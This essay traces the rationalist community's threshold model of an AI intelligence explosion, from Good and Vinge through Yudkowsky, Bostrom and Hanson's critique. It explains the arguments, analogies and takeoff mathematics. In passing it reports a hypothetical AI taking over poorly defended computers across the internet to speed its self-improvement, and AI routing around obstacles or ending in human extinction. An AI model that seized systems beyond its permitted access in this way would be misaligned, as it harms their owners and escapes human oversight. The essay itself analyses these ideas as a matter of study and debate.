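# The rationalist community's threshold model of the AI singularity, and the criticism of it

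## The rationalist community and the idea of an intelligence explosion

The rationalist community is a movement that formed around a group of blogs, chiefly Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten). Its members draw on probability theory and the psychology of bias to try to hold truer beliefs and act on them more effectively. Advanced AI has long been one of their main subjects. Many have held the threshold model, the view that AI will at some point cross a threshold past which small further gains bring a very large rise in intelligence, and machines go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Critics find the model crude and say it leaves out bottlenecks, the resources needed to test new ideas, and the limits on what any intelligence can do. Some add that rationalists hold it as dogma.

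### From a mailing list to a movement

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the rationalist community, which exists partly because of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. In 2000 he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He also ran SL4, a mailing list for people who took superintelligent machines seriously. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, the people he argued with there exasperated him, and he tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. He then worked on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought such work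 required, hoping to find and train other researchers.

Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality, opened in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. LessWrong followed in February 2009, seeded with Yudkowsky's old posts, and Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as his own blog. LessWrong was a forum about clear thinking, but it also had a recruiting purpose from the start. Yudkowsky nonetheless barred all talk of the singularity and of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) until the end of April 2009. Users began calling these the topics that must not be named, a phrase preserved in LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*.

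Around 2013 the community scattered. Many core members stopped posting on LessWrong, and Scott Alexander, one of its most popular writers, started Slate Star Codex. In the same year the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) said it changed its name because it had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to an unrelated body called Singularity University, and the two names were easily confused. It had also handed its rationality teaching to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, to concentrate on research.

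The rationalist community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents called themselves effective altruists. Funding also links the two. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. The community is tied even more closely to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, because Yudkowsky built the community partly to recruit people for that work.

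### Good's argument

The reasoning that Yudkowsky took up goes back to the first decades of computing. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The version that everyone quotes comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and then gave an argument that fits in a paragraph:

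1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

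The definition supports the argument through step 3, because a machine that outperforms everyone at everything also outperforms them at designing machines. Step 4 does not follow from the definition, because each new machine might be harder to improve than the last, and the improvements could then gradually stop. The argument also does not establish how long each round of redesign takes.

Good also made a claim that looks much like the threshold model about the gap before step 1, between a machine of ordinary human ability and an ultraintelligent one. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody need build a machine as clever as a man, since there is an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could "fairly probably" build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. Three years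 before, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had made the point by writing that the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, but a further small percentage would reach "the baby Newton and better". He supported this with an analogy to evolution, which took billions of years to produce the human baby, with creatures in human form appearing only in the last million. The analogy is suggestive, but the time evolution took is a poor guide to an engineer's costs.

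Good was less sure of this than the famous paragraph suggests. In the 1962 essay, he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that were only "fantastically useful" for looking things up, though he thought this unlikely. In a note, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become unmanageable, as companies and countries can. An associate editor of the volume added a comment to the essay, saying that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even an excellent artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

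His dates were wrong. In the earlier essay he guessed 1978, and in the later one he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. He did better on the design, expecting a very large artificial neural network that learned through reinforcement and handled ordinary language with ease. He underrated the difficulty of building the first machine, but that error does not affect step 4.

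### Vinge and the word "singularity"

Good wrote of an "explosion", and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the word "singularity" to a wide public. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes: a superhuman computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

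Vinge expected rapid change because of a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because variations have to be tried out in the world. People can run "what ifs" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds able to run such simulations even faster would differ from people as people differ from other animals, and could make still more intelligent minds in less time. He called the result a singularity because people's existing ways of modelling the world would stop working and "a new reality" would take over. His singularity is mainly a limit on what people can foresee, and does not require a quantity to grow without bound in a finite time, which the word can mean in mathematics.

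Two passages in the paper by Vinge, who made the singularity famous, bear on the later quarrel. Vinge expected the breakthrough to surprise even the researchers responsible for it, and imagined them protesting that their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". He also gave a bottleneck argument for why the singularity might not occur. In that scenario, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and the world would have very powerful computers in which nothing ever woke up.

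### Three schools, and the one the rationalists chose

By the 2000s, the word "singularity" had so many meanings that Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

Yudkowsky associated the first view, accelerating change, with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It holds that technology speeds up because existing technology helps people develop more. In the strong version, progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which let a forecaster date the arrival of AI fairly precisely. He associated the second view, the event horizon, with Vinge. It holds that once minds smarter than human ones exist, the future will be stranger than new gadgets alone could make it. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all, just as nobody could know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move without playing at its level. Yudkowsky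 listed Good and himself under the third view, the intelligence explosion. It holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fission in a nuclear pile that has gone critical, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

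Yudkowsky thought that the schools' core claims support one another but that their strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 is predicting what the second school calls unpredictable. That person also assumes a steady pace, which the third school denies.

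The community adopted the third school. On his website Yudkowsky wrote that the kind of singularity he worked on "has little to do with Moore's Law", and advised readers to forget the word "singularity". Evidence that chips are improving more slowly therefore weakens the case for Kurzweil's curves, but has little bearing on a claim about minds that improve minds. The meaning of the word has continued to shift. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was now under way, but described it as one long exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is closer to Kurzweil's view than to Good's.

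Yudkowsky himself had not always kept the schools apart. In 1996, on a mailing list for transhumanists, he argued that if computing power doubles every two years, then once the researchers are themselves computers it will double every two *subjective* years. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years, at which point computing power is infinite, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Hanson (1996) replied in two lines that computer power is not smartness and that the doubling in subjective time needed a more detailed argument. Two years later Yudkowsky (1998) conceded that the calculation was an illustration and that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He based his argument on positive feedback instead, and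 still expected the singularity to come between one hour and one year after the first machine of superhuman scientific ability. He has since called everything he produced up to 2002 obsolete, but he has kept the feedback argument.

### Feedback that dies out and feedback that runs away

In this dispute, a superintelligence is a mind much more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement means that AI develops better AI, which is then better at developing AI. An intelligence explosion is the sharp acceleration that may follow. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes days to months, and a slow one takes years to decades.

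Feedback leads to an explosion only if each round returns more than went into it. A shout in a stairwell echoes off the walls, but each echo is weaker than the last, and the sound dies out. When a microphone is too near its own loudspeaker, the amplifier adds to the sound on every pass, and within a second or so a howl fills the room. If each round returns nine-tenths of the sound, one clap adds up to ten claps' worth in total. If each round returns eleven-tenths, the sound is more than a hundred times as loud after fifty rounds. The howl stops growing when the amplifier reaches its maximum output, and nobody in the debate thinks that intelligence could grow without limit either. The participants disagree about where the limit lies and how long one round takes.

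### What the dispute is about

The first dispute is over whether there is a threshold at all, and the word has two meanings. A capability threshold is a level of ability or scale at which a mind becomes far more powerful because a last missing part is in place. Good's easy step from the baby to the baby Newton and Vinge's small change of parameters are both examples. A feedback threshold is the point at which each improvement in AI brings about more than one further improvement of the same size, as when the microphone starts to howl. Either could exist without the other. Human engineers might stumble on a last missing part before AI did any research of its own, and AI might pass the feedback threshold with rounds of improvement so slow that nobody noticed a jump. Critics also suggest several bottlenecks that could blunt the effect, meaning steps that nobody can speed up and that therefore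 limit the whole process. A brilliant artificial researcher would still have to wait for chips and experimental results, and some problems may not be solvable with any amount of intelligence.

Rationalists have never agreed about the intelligence explosion. Hanson, who objected in 1996, helped to launch the community's first blog and debated the question there with Yudkowsky at length in 2008. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and well-known contributor to LessWrong, thinks an intelligence explosion very likely but predicts a slow takeoff. In a 2023 survey of LessWrong users, the median answer was 2030 for artificial general intelligence and 2040 for the singularity. The ten-year gap is weak evidence that respondents did not agree on a takeoff of days or months. It is weak because *singularity* had no settled meaning in the survey. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* mentions both a point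 beyond which nobody can predict and an explosive growth of the economy. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the central quantity, how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, as a set of open questions.

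## The case for a threshold, as its defenders state it

Yudkowsky gives the fullest defence of the threshold model. He often argues for a feedback threshold and a capability threshold within a page of each other, so they are easy to mistake for a single claim, but his grounds for them differ. He bases the feedback threshold on how improvements compound, an argument that would apply to anything that improves itself. He infers the capability threshold mostly from one event, the divergence of humans from the other apes.

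### A pile that goes critical

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky compared AI with two older processes. Natural selection improves organisms, but its own machinery of mutation and selection stays much the same. People accumulate knowledge, but their brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years. An AI could rewrite its own code, including the code that does the rewriting, so Yudkowsky argued that it "might make a huge jump in intelligence after reaching some threshold of criticality".

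"Criticality" is a term from nuclear physics. Yudkowsky explained it with the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. He chose the example partly to answer people who pointed to the slow progress of AI. The physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" only nine years before the reaction.

The team stacked uranium and graphite in layers. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of fissions each fission directly causes. If k is 0.9994, one fission leads to about 1,700 in all before the reaction dies out. If k is 1.0006, the number of fissions keeps growing until something stops it.

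Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. His crew controlled the pile with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. For the test, he had the last rod drawn out a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and then levelled off at the level he had predicted. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and told the team that this time the count would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

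Yudkowsky drew two lessons from this. The first is that a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect. The physicists added material steadily, and neutrons behaved the same way on both sides of the critical point, yet a chain reaction dies out in a pile at 0.9994 and grows in one at 1.0006. Steady research could likewise carry AI past the feedback threshold without any sudden change in its pace. The second is that the speed of research is a poor guide to the speed of what it produces. The physicists took years to get a pile built, but the speed of the reaction then depended on the neutrons.

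The comparison concerns how quickly a single nuclear pile changes from almost inert to highly reactive, as AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains. Readers can easily mistake it for a comparison to the force of atomic bombs.

The Chicago pile also shows that a k above 1 does not by itself make growth fast. Every 100 fissions release about 242 neutrons almost at once and 1.58 more some ten seconds later on average. These delayed neutrons stretch the average generation to roughly a tenth of a second. About 1,200 generations therefore fit into two minutes, which at a k of 1.0006 is enough to double the reaction. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, and nobody could have moved a rod in time. For AI, the generation time is how long one round of self-improvement takes. Yudkowsky pointed out that transistors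 work much faster than neurons. That affects how fast an AI could think, but a round of self-improvement may also include training and testing a successor.

A deeper difference is that the neutrons do not change k, which the physicists set by adding layers and moving rods, but each improvement in a self-improving AI can change the odds of the next. It can raise them by making the AI a better designer, or lower them by using up one of the easy improvements. The pile therefore clearly illustrates a feedback threshold, but gives no reason to think that AI will reach one. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he intended no argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He added that a heap of uranium does not push a cadmium rod back out, whereas a rational agent will look for a way around an obstacle.

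He also stressed that Fermi could predict each levelling-off because he had a theory of neutrons, and that nobody has a comparable theory of minds. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of the 2025 book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares of MIRI, describes the danger of an effect that Fermi didn't know about. By the time he stopped the reaction, the neutron flux had grown about 16,000-fold. If some unknown effect at that intensity had raised k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could drop in the emergency cadmium, Chicago would now have an exclusion zone.

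In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky wrote that he tended to assume large jumps because the assumption was conservative, because it discouraged people from building AI they did not understand, and because he thought such jumps probable. Only the third is a reason to believe that the jumps will happen, since the first two concern how to plan under uncertainty. He declined to offer narrow confidence intervals on the subject.

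### The keyhole

An AI whose k stayed close to 1 for decades would improve gradually and give people time to adjust. In a post for his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that k is unlikely to stay that close to 1 for so long.

Yudkowsky began with the difference between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. If the owner spends it, total earnings grow in a straight line, y = mt, where t is time and m is the rate of return. If the owner reinvests it, the rate of growth is proportional to the sum already there, dy/dt = my, which gives exponential growth, y = e^(mt). He thought knowledge had grown roughly exponentially or faster even though human brains had stayed constant. Once research produces a better researcher, its output goes back into the process that made it. His slogan was that Moore's law is exponential now, and it would be odd if it stayed exponential with the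 improving computers doing the research.

He argued that once the output is fed back into the process, it should either peter out quickly or go into a "hard takeoff", which he also called "FOOM". A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns to offset the compounding almost exactly through every change of hardware and method, which he likened to flying through a keyhole.

One reader correctly objected that the equation contains no keyhole. The formula for steady exponential growth, dy/dt = my, has a solution for every value of m, from one that doubles ability each second to one that doubles it each century, and nothing in the mathematics separates fast from slow.

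Yudkowsky's better argument appears in his replies to readers, where he described the keyhole as the human timescale. A process that runs on transistors has no reason to match the pace of human institutions, so to humans it will look either stuck or explosive. Suppose someone knows only that the doubling time is between one second and a thousand years, a range of more than ten powers of ten. If they spread their belief evenly over those powers of ten, they would give roughly a one-in-seven chance that the doubling time is between one and thirty years, a range of only about one and a half powers of ten.

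Another reader pointed out that an AI starts out tied to the human timescale, because people do all the early work on it, perhaps for many years, and it continues to depend on the human economy for parts. The same reader asked how Yudkowsky could call a gentle takeoff unlikely after saying that no mathematics could predict the trajectory of a hard one. Yudkowsky answered that predicting an asteroid's path and estimating the size of a keyhole are different problems. That is true, but an estimate of the keyhole's size still depends on the range of possible speeds, which he had not measured. The argument gives some reason to doubt a smooth takeoff but less reason to expect an explosion, because a process that misses the keyhole may also gradually stop.

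The post also described how an AI below the threshold might suddenly cross it. Yudkowsky imagined a system running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that its current plans will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents a lot of computing power. Even if 10,000 times the hardware makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, each later improvement runs on all the new machines and so does more to produce the next. The added hardware raises k without changing the AI's methods, just as adding uranium raises k without changing how neutrons behave.

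He expected the main event at a different point, when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. Such a system would have to be able to rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own source code. This point is a threshold of both kinds, because gaining the capability starts the feedback.

### The last gear

Defenders of a capability threshold draw their evidence from human evolution. For millions of years, natural selection acted on our ancestors with roughly steady pressure, and their brains grew in small steps while keeping the same general plan. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with a prefrontal cortex about six times as large, but it has no new organ for engineering. Yet within the last few tens of thousands of years, as Yudkowsky put it in the 2008 chapter, people went "from caves to skyscrapers in the blink of an evolutionary eye". If a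 small final change in brain design can make such a difference in ability, then programmers who improve an AI little by little may see a similar jump, even without recursive self-improvement.

Yudkowsky also used the comparison to argue that if each step up in intelligence required many times more computing power than the last, evolution could hardly have produced humans with such a modest increase in brain size. Hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas he suggested that a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He did not think that a thousandfold increase in hardware would produce a thousandfold increase in intelligence, but he added that his doubt was no substitute for a calculation.

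In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky treated the evolutionary evidence more cautiously than his summaries of it might imply. He wrote that the contrast between people and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a mind that becomes far more powerful once the last component is in place. The two lineages have been separate long enough for many complex adaptations to appear in one of them, so the difference could be the cumulative result of a long cascade. As evidence for a threshold, he cited the similarity of the two brains and the sudden sophistication of human tools and artefacts.

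Yudkowsky also saw a problem with comparing the last change to a missing gear. An engineer can leave one gear out of a finished machine, but evolution cannot, because every ancestor has to survive without it. Anyone who believes in a last change must therefore explain what it was. Yudkowsky's first candidate was reflection, the ability of a brain to model or control itself. Another was a change in motivation, such as greater curiosity. If the change was in motivation, earlier brains already had much of the necessary power and used it for other things. An AI with the right motives might then show no jump, and would instead be more effective at early stages than the history of evolution suggests.

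### The distance from the village idiot to Einstein

A steady rise in an AI's intelligence could also look like a jump because people judge intelligence on the wrong scale. Yudkowsky used to show lecture audiences a line that ran from "village idiot" to "Einstein", the range people meet in daily life. He then replaced it with one that placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, with much more room to their right. In *My Childhood Role Model*, a May 2008 essay, he wrote that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and perhaps some minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain is much more different. An AI that climbed this scale steadily would seem stupid for a long time and then pass the whole human range quickly.

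The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit and told Yudkowsky that it looked wrong, because Einstein should be far off to the right. Hofstadter's placement is right if the line measures what people achieve. Yudkowsky was measuring differences in the design of brains, and by that measure he had a good case. But a forecaster needs to know how much engineering effort it takes to get from one point to the next, and neither measure provides that.

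Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, illustrates the idea with dates. Alexander first supposed a scale like IQ, with the village idiot at 60, the average person at 100 and Einstein at 200, on which computers gain two points a year. He then changed the spacing to reflect how much evolution separates each kind of mind from the next. Going from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees took about fifty million years and major changes to the brain, going from chimpanzees to people took about five million years and small changes, and going from an average person to Einstein needed only ordinary variation. The dates show the effect of the spacing and are not predictions.

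| Level of ability | Everyday scale | Year reached | Evolutionary scale | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average person | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |
| As far above Einstein as Einstein is above the village idiot | 340 | 2190 | 110 | 2060 |

Computers gain two points a year on both scales from the chimpanzee's level onwards. Going from the average person to Einstein takes them fifty years on one scale and one year on the other, even though progress never accelerates and no final missing part is added. The argument therefore doesn't depend on either threshold. It requires only that the human range be narrow on whatever scale AI is advancing along.

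Alexander supported the second spacing with the history of computer Go. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a large head start. As of September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The final stretch was fast, but going from child to champion took more than eighteen years, which is a long time to cross a range that is supposed to be narrow.

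He then considered a faster takeoff. A human-level program moved from AlphaGo's hardware to the largest supercomputer of 2016 would have had about two hundred times the computing power, so even if its thoughts stayed the same, it would have them two hundred times faster. If it then turned to AI research, each breakthrough could speed up the next, which he illustrated with a calendar of ever more frequent discoveries. Programmers would see modest benefits from advances until the program reached a "critical mass", after which a tiny advance would set off this feedback loop. He said nobody could be sure of this scenario and called it "just one more possibility".

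### Where Yudkowsky is surest

Yudkowsky later explicitly distinguished his two claims. In September 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and funder of AI safety research, summarised Yudkowsky's position as a pit in the space of possible minds, where an AI that comes close enough to the edge is bound to fall in and improve catastrophically. Tallinn added that the sudden change could come from recursive feedback, but that turning up the settings of a machine learning experiment would also be enough.

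Yudkowsky replied that these were separate propositions. He was close to certain that an AI that becomes capable enough can go on to reach superintelligence. Before that point, he said, there might also be "a slide", a period in which ability grew quickly because developers used more computing power or longer training. His model did not strongly constrain how fast a slide would go. The two might coincide, but did not have to.

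Yudkowsky used the mathematician John von Neumann as his marker for a high enough level of intelligence. He thought a von Neumann who could think at high speed, read his own source code and test modified copies of himself could very likely start the runaway process. He considered this clear for minds well above that level and was less sure about minds below it, but he warned that his uncertainty was not evidence that AI must reach von Neumann's level before the process starts.

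The threshold claim is narrower than the familiar picture of a program that becomes conscious and redesigns itself overnight. Many people who expect a slow takeoff could accept that a mind much smarter than von Neumann's would be good at improving AI. They disagree with the threshold's defenders about how much will have changed before such a mind exists, and about how quickly it could turn its ideas into a better successor.

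### Bostrom's crossover

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-edited the 2008 volume, gave the argument its most orderly form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. This equation is true by definition, so it cannot show that a takeoff will be fast. Someone who expects a fast takeoff still has to argue that effort will rise or that resistance will stay low.

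Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. A project might have everything ready except one insight, and advance quickly once that was found. A system might contain specialised tricks and a general reasoner, and use whichever gave the better answer. The reasoner could then improve for years without visible effect, until it overtook the tricks and the whole system began to improve at the reasoner's pace. An AI that learned to read as well as a ten-year-old, but at a computer's speed, might absorb a large library within weeks. A project could also buy more hardware.

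The effort put into improving the system would grow as success attracted money and researchers. The system would later reach what Bostrom called crossover, the point at which it supplies more of that effort than everyone outside it. From then on, any gain in its ability would also increase the effort going into its improvement.

Bostrom worked through two cases. In the simpler one, recalcitrance is constant and the AI does all the work, which gives exponential growth. In the other, people apply constant effort c and the system's ability I doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as ability rises, in proportion to 1/I. At crossover the AI's effort matches the outside effort, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, the one after it 4.7 and the one after that 2.7. Exactly 18 months after crossover,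 ability becomes infinite in the formula, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense, though Bostrom noted that physical limits would break the assumptions before then. Growth is this steep because the model assumes that human effort was constant while ability doubled. If effort had been growing too, recalcitrance must have fallen less or not at all, and ability would grow more slowly after crossover.

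An AI could pass crossover without ever reaching the feedback threshold, because crossover depends on who is doing the work, not on how much each piece of work yields.

*Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, sets out the chapter's argument in ten steps and marks the ones Bostrom left unstated. For the argument to work, the ratio of effort to recalcitrance must stay high until crossover. Either that high ratio must produce explosive growth by itself, or crossover must be near. Recalcitrance must also not grow much between crossover and superintelligence. The post's author was not persuaded, and thought the most controversial assumption was the one about what happens before crossover.

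An example in the post shows how far away crossover can be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its employees spend half a per cent of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05 per cent of their time, so Google makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. To get strong feedback, a company would have to produce most of what its own workers need, and few projects come close to that.

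The author also doubted Bostrom's sources of low recalcitrance. A project that found reading or extra hardware useful would use them on the way to human-level ability and would not leave them for afterwards. The history of language models has supported that doubt, since developers trained them on huge collections of text, and on as many chips as they could afford, long before the models approached human ability in most subjects. Bostrom's own conclusion left room for such surprises. He considered a takeoff within years or less more likely than one over decades, but did not exclude the slow one. (By "fast" he meant minutes to days, and he called months to years "moderate".)

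More recent writers have tied the feedback threshold to the full automation of AI research. Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes systems that could handle the whole cycle of development, from framing a research question to testing the finished model. It examines the hypothesis that such systems would set off an intelligence explosion. An outside observer could in principle look for this threshold, which would be hard to do if the threshold were a single missing component.

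### What Yudkowsky asked others to measure

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the argument into a research programme. The central unknown was how much intelligence a mind gains by improving itself, which he called "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He quoted a compact version of the issue from the philosopher David Chalmers, who called it the proportionality thesis: among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

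Yudkowsky set out three positions as different values of k, and gave each an argument.

If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". On many problems in computer science, a steady gain in performance requires exponentially more computing. An AI that invests an amount of work w then gets back only log(w), so millions of artificial von Neumanns would accomplish little more than one. If w is 1,000, the first round returns about 6.91. Reinvesting that raises the return to about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

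If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. The world economy already consists of clever agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it grows exponentially without exploding. No single AI would matter much among billions of people, so AI would gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy.

If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, the result is the "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky again cited evolution as evidence. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, though one might expect that if each gain were exponentially harder to achieve. A footnote describes this argument as "incredibly oversimplified". He added that people have never been able to reinvest the gains from agriculture or science in faster neurons or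 larger brains, and that an AI could do the equivalent.

He asked other researchers to write each position as an explicit curve of returns on investment and to say which facts about the past would refute it. Evidence from hominid evolution, Moore's law and chess programs could then count for or against a definite claim. He hoped to learn whether self-improving AI could go critical at all, though he did not expect anyone to match Fermi's precision.

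A related question was whether one project would pull far ahead of the rest or many would advance together. Yudkowsky leaned towards a single project, because very high returns would magnify even a lead of a few days. Hanson's arguments had moved him somewhat towards the other view. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared improvements, and if AI projects traded ideas as freely, none could get far ahead.

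In the same report, Yudkowsky compared two processes that had failed to start an intelligence explosion. Natural selection had searched through perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms without foresight, while human engineers had worked on AI for about sixty years with much foresight but far less searching. An AI less clever than the engineers, but able to test many more designs, might succeed where both had failed. But programs had repeatedly entered this unexplored territory without starting an explosion. He therefore put the chance that the next such step would start one at "much less than 50%", which is surprising given his reputation, though he thought it much more likely that some step would do so over the following decades.

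### "Probably"

Yudkowsky and Soares give their current position in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their answer is "Probably." They grant that AI is improving smoothly by some measures, but reply that the neutron multiplication factor in a nuclear pile also moves smoothly from just below one to just above it. They again compare humans with chimpanzees, and infer that intelligence has at least one threshold.

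The defenders do not know where any threshold lies. Reaching one might take only a model three or four times larger, or it might take a new architecture and a decade of research. They give the sizes of past models in a note: GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), GPT-3 had 175 billion, and GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That is a thousandfold increase over four years. An increase like the one from chimpanzee to human brain size is therefore small for AI, and developers have made it repeatedly, so size alone evidently does not make the argument about brains apply to machines.

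Yudkowsky and Soares say that language and science may have been the turning points for people, but that neither need be a threshold for AI, which has had some knowledge of both from the start. AI might instead cross a threshold by gaining long-term memory, the ability to keep learning, or something nobody has thought of. They say a threshold could also arise from AI that builds smarter AI, and they call an explosion of unprecedented speed through recursive self-improvement "decently likely".

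Their wider argument, that superintelligence would kill everyone, does not depend on any of this. It requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, whether that takes weeks or decades. *If Anyone Builds It* instead uses thresholds as a reason to act early. If a threshold lies ahead at an unknown distance, people who wait until AI is slightly better than they are at everything may have very little time left.

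## The rival views: gradual acceleration, or no explosion at all

Critics of the threshold model fall into two groups, which disagree with each other about as much as they do with Yudkowsky. Hanson and Christiano expect AI to speed up the world economy enormously, but doubt that this will happen abruptly or in a single laboratory. The philosopher David Thorstad and the technology writer Kevin Kelly see no good reason to expect an explosion at all.

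### Hanson's many small innovations

Hanson expected a dramatic acceleration in economic growth, but he disputed a *local* explosion, in which one small project accelerates this much by itself and overtakes everybody else. He counts three times when the growth rate of the human economy rose a hundredfold or more: with whatever first set humans apart (perhaps language), with farming, and with industry. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, objected to extending graphs of past growth to a machine that redesigns itself. Hanson extended them anyway. He expected that some time in the next century, over several years, the world economy would start to grow a hundred or a thousand times faster, and guessed that output might then double every week to month.

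He had some historical grounds for doubting that. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely, but the two groups had few ways to share what they knew. Farming spread about half through farmers taking territory and half through their neighbours copying them and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh, an early centre of the Industrial Revolution, gained something from its head start but did not come to dominate the world, because it needed a large economy around it and other places could copy its methods.

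Hanson also estimated that for an AI to go from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week, its capability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. If its builders found twenty deep insights, each of which doubled the system's power and so helped them find the next, its power would grow by a factor of about a million, or six orders of magnitude, which he called "nowhere near enough". Yudkowsky replied that he had something slower in mind. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to the critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it mastered nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule), and further growth after that. Hanson's twenty insights would be just enough to reach the top of that range. Much of the gap between their estimates comes from their different views of how much power an AI needs before it can outpace everyone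 else.

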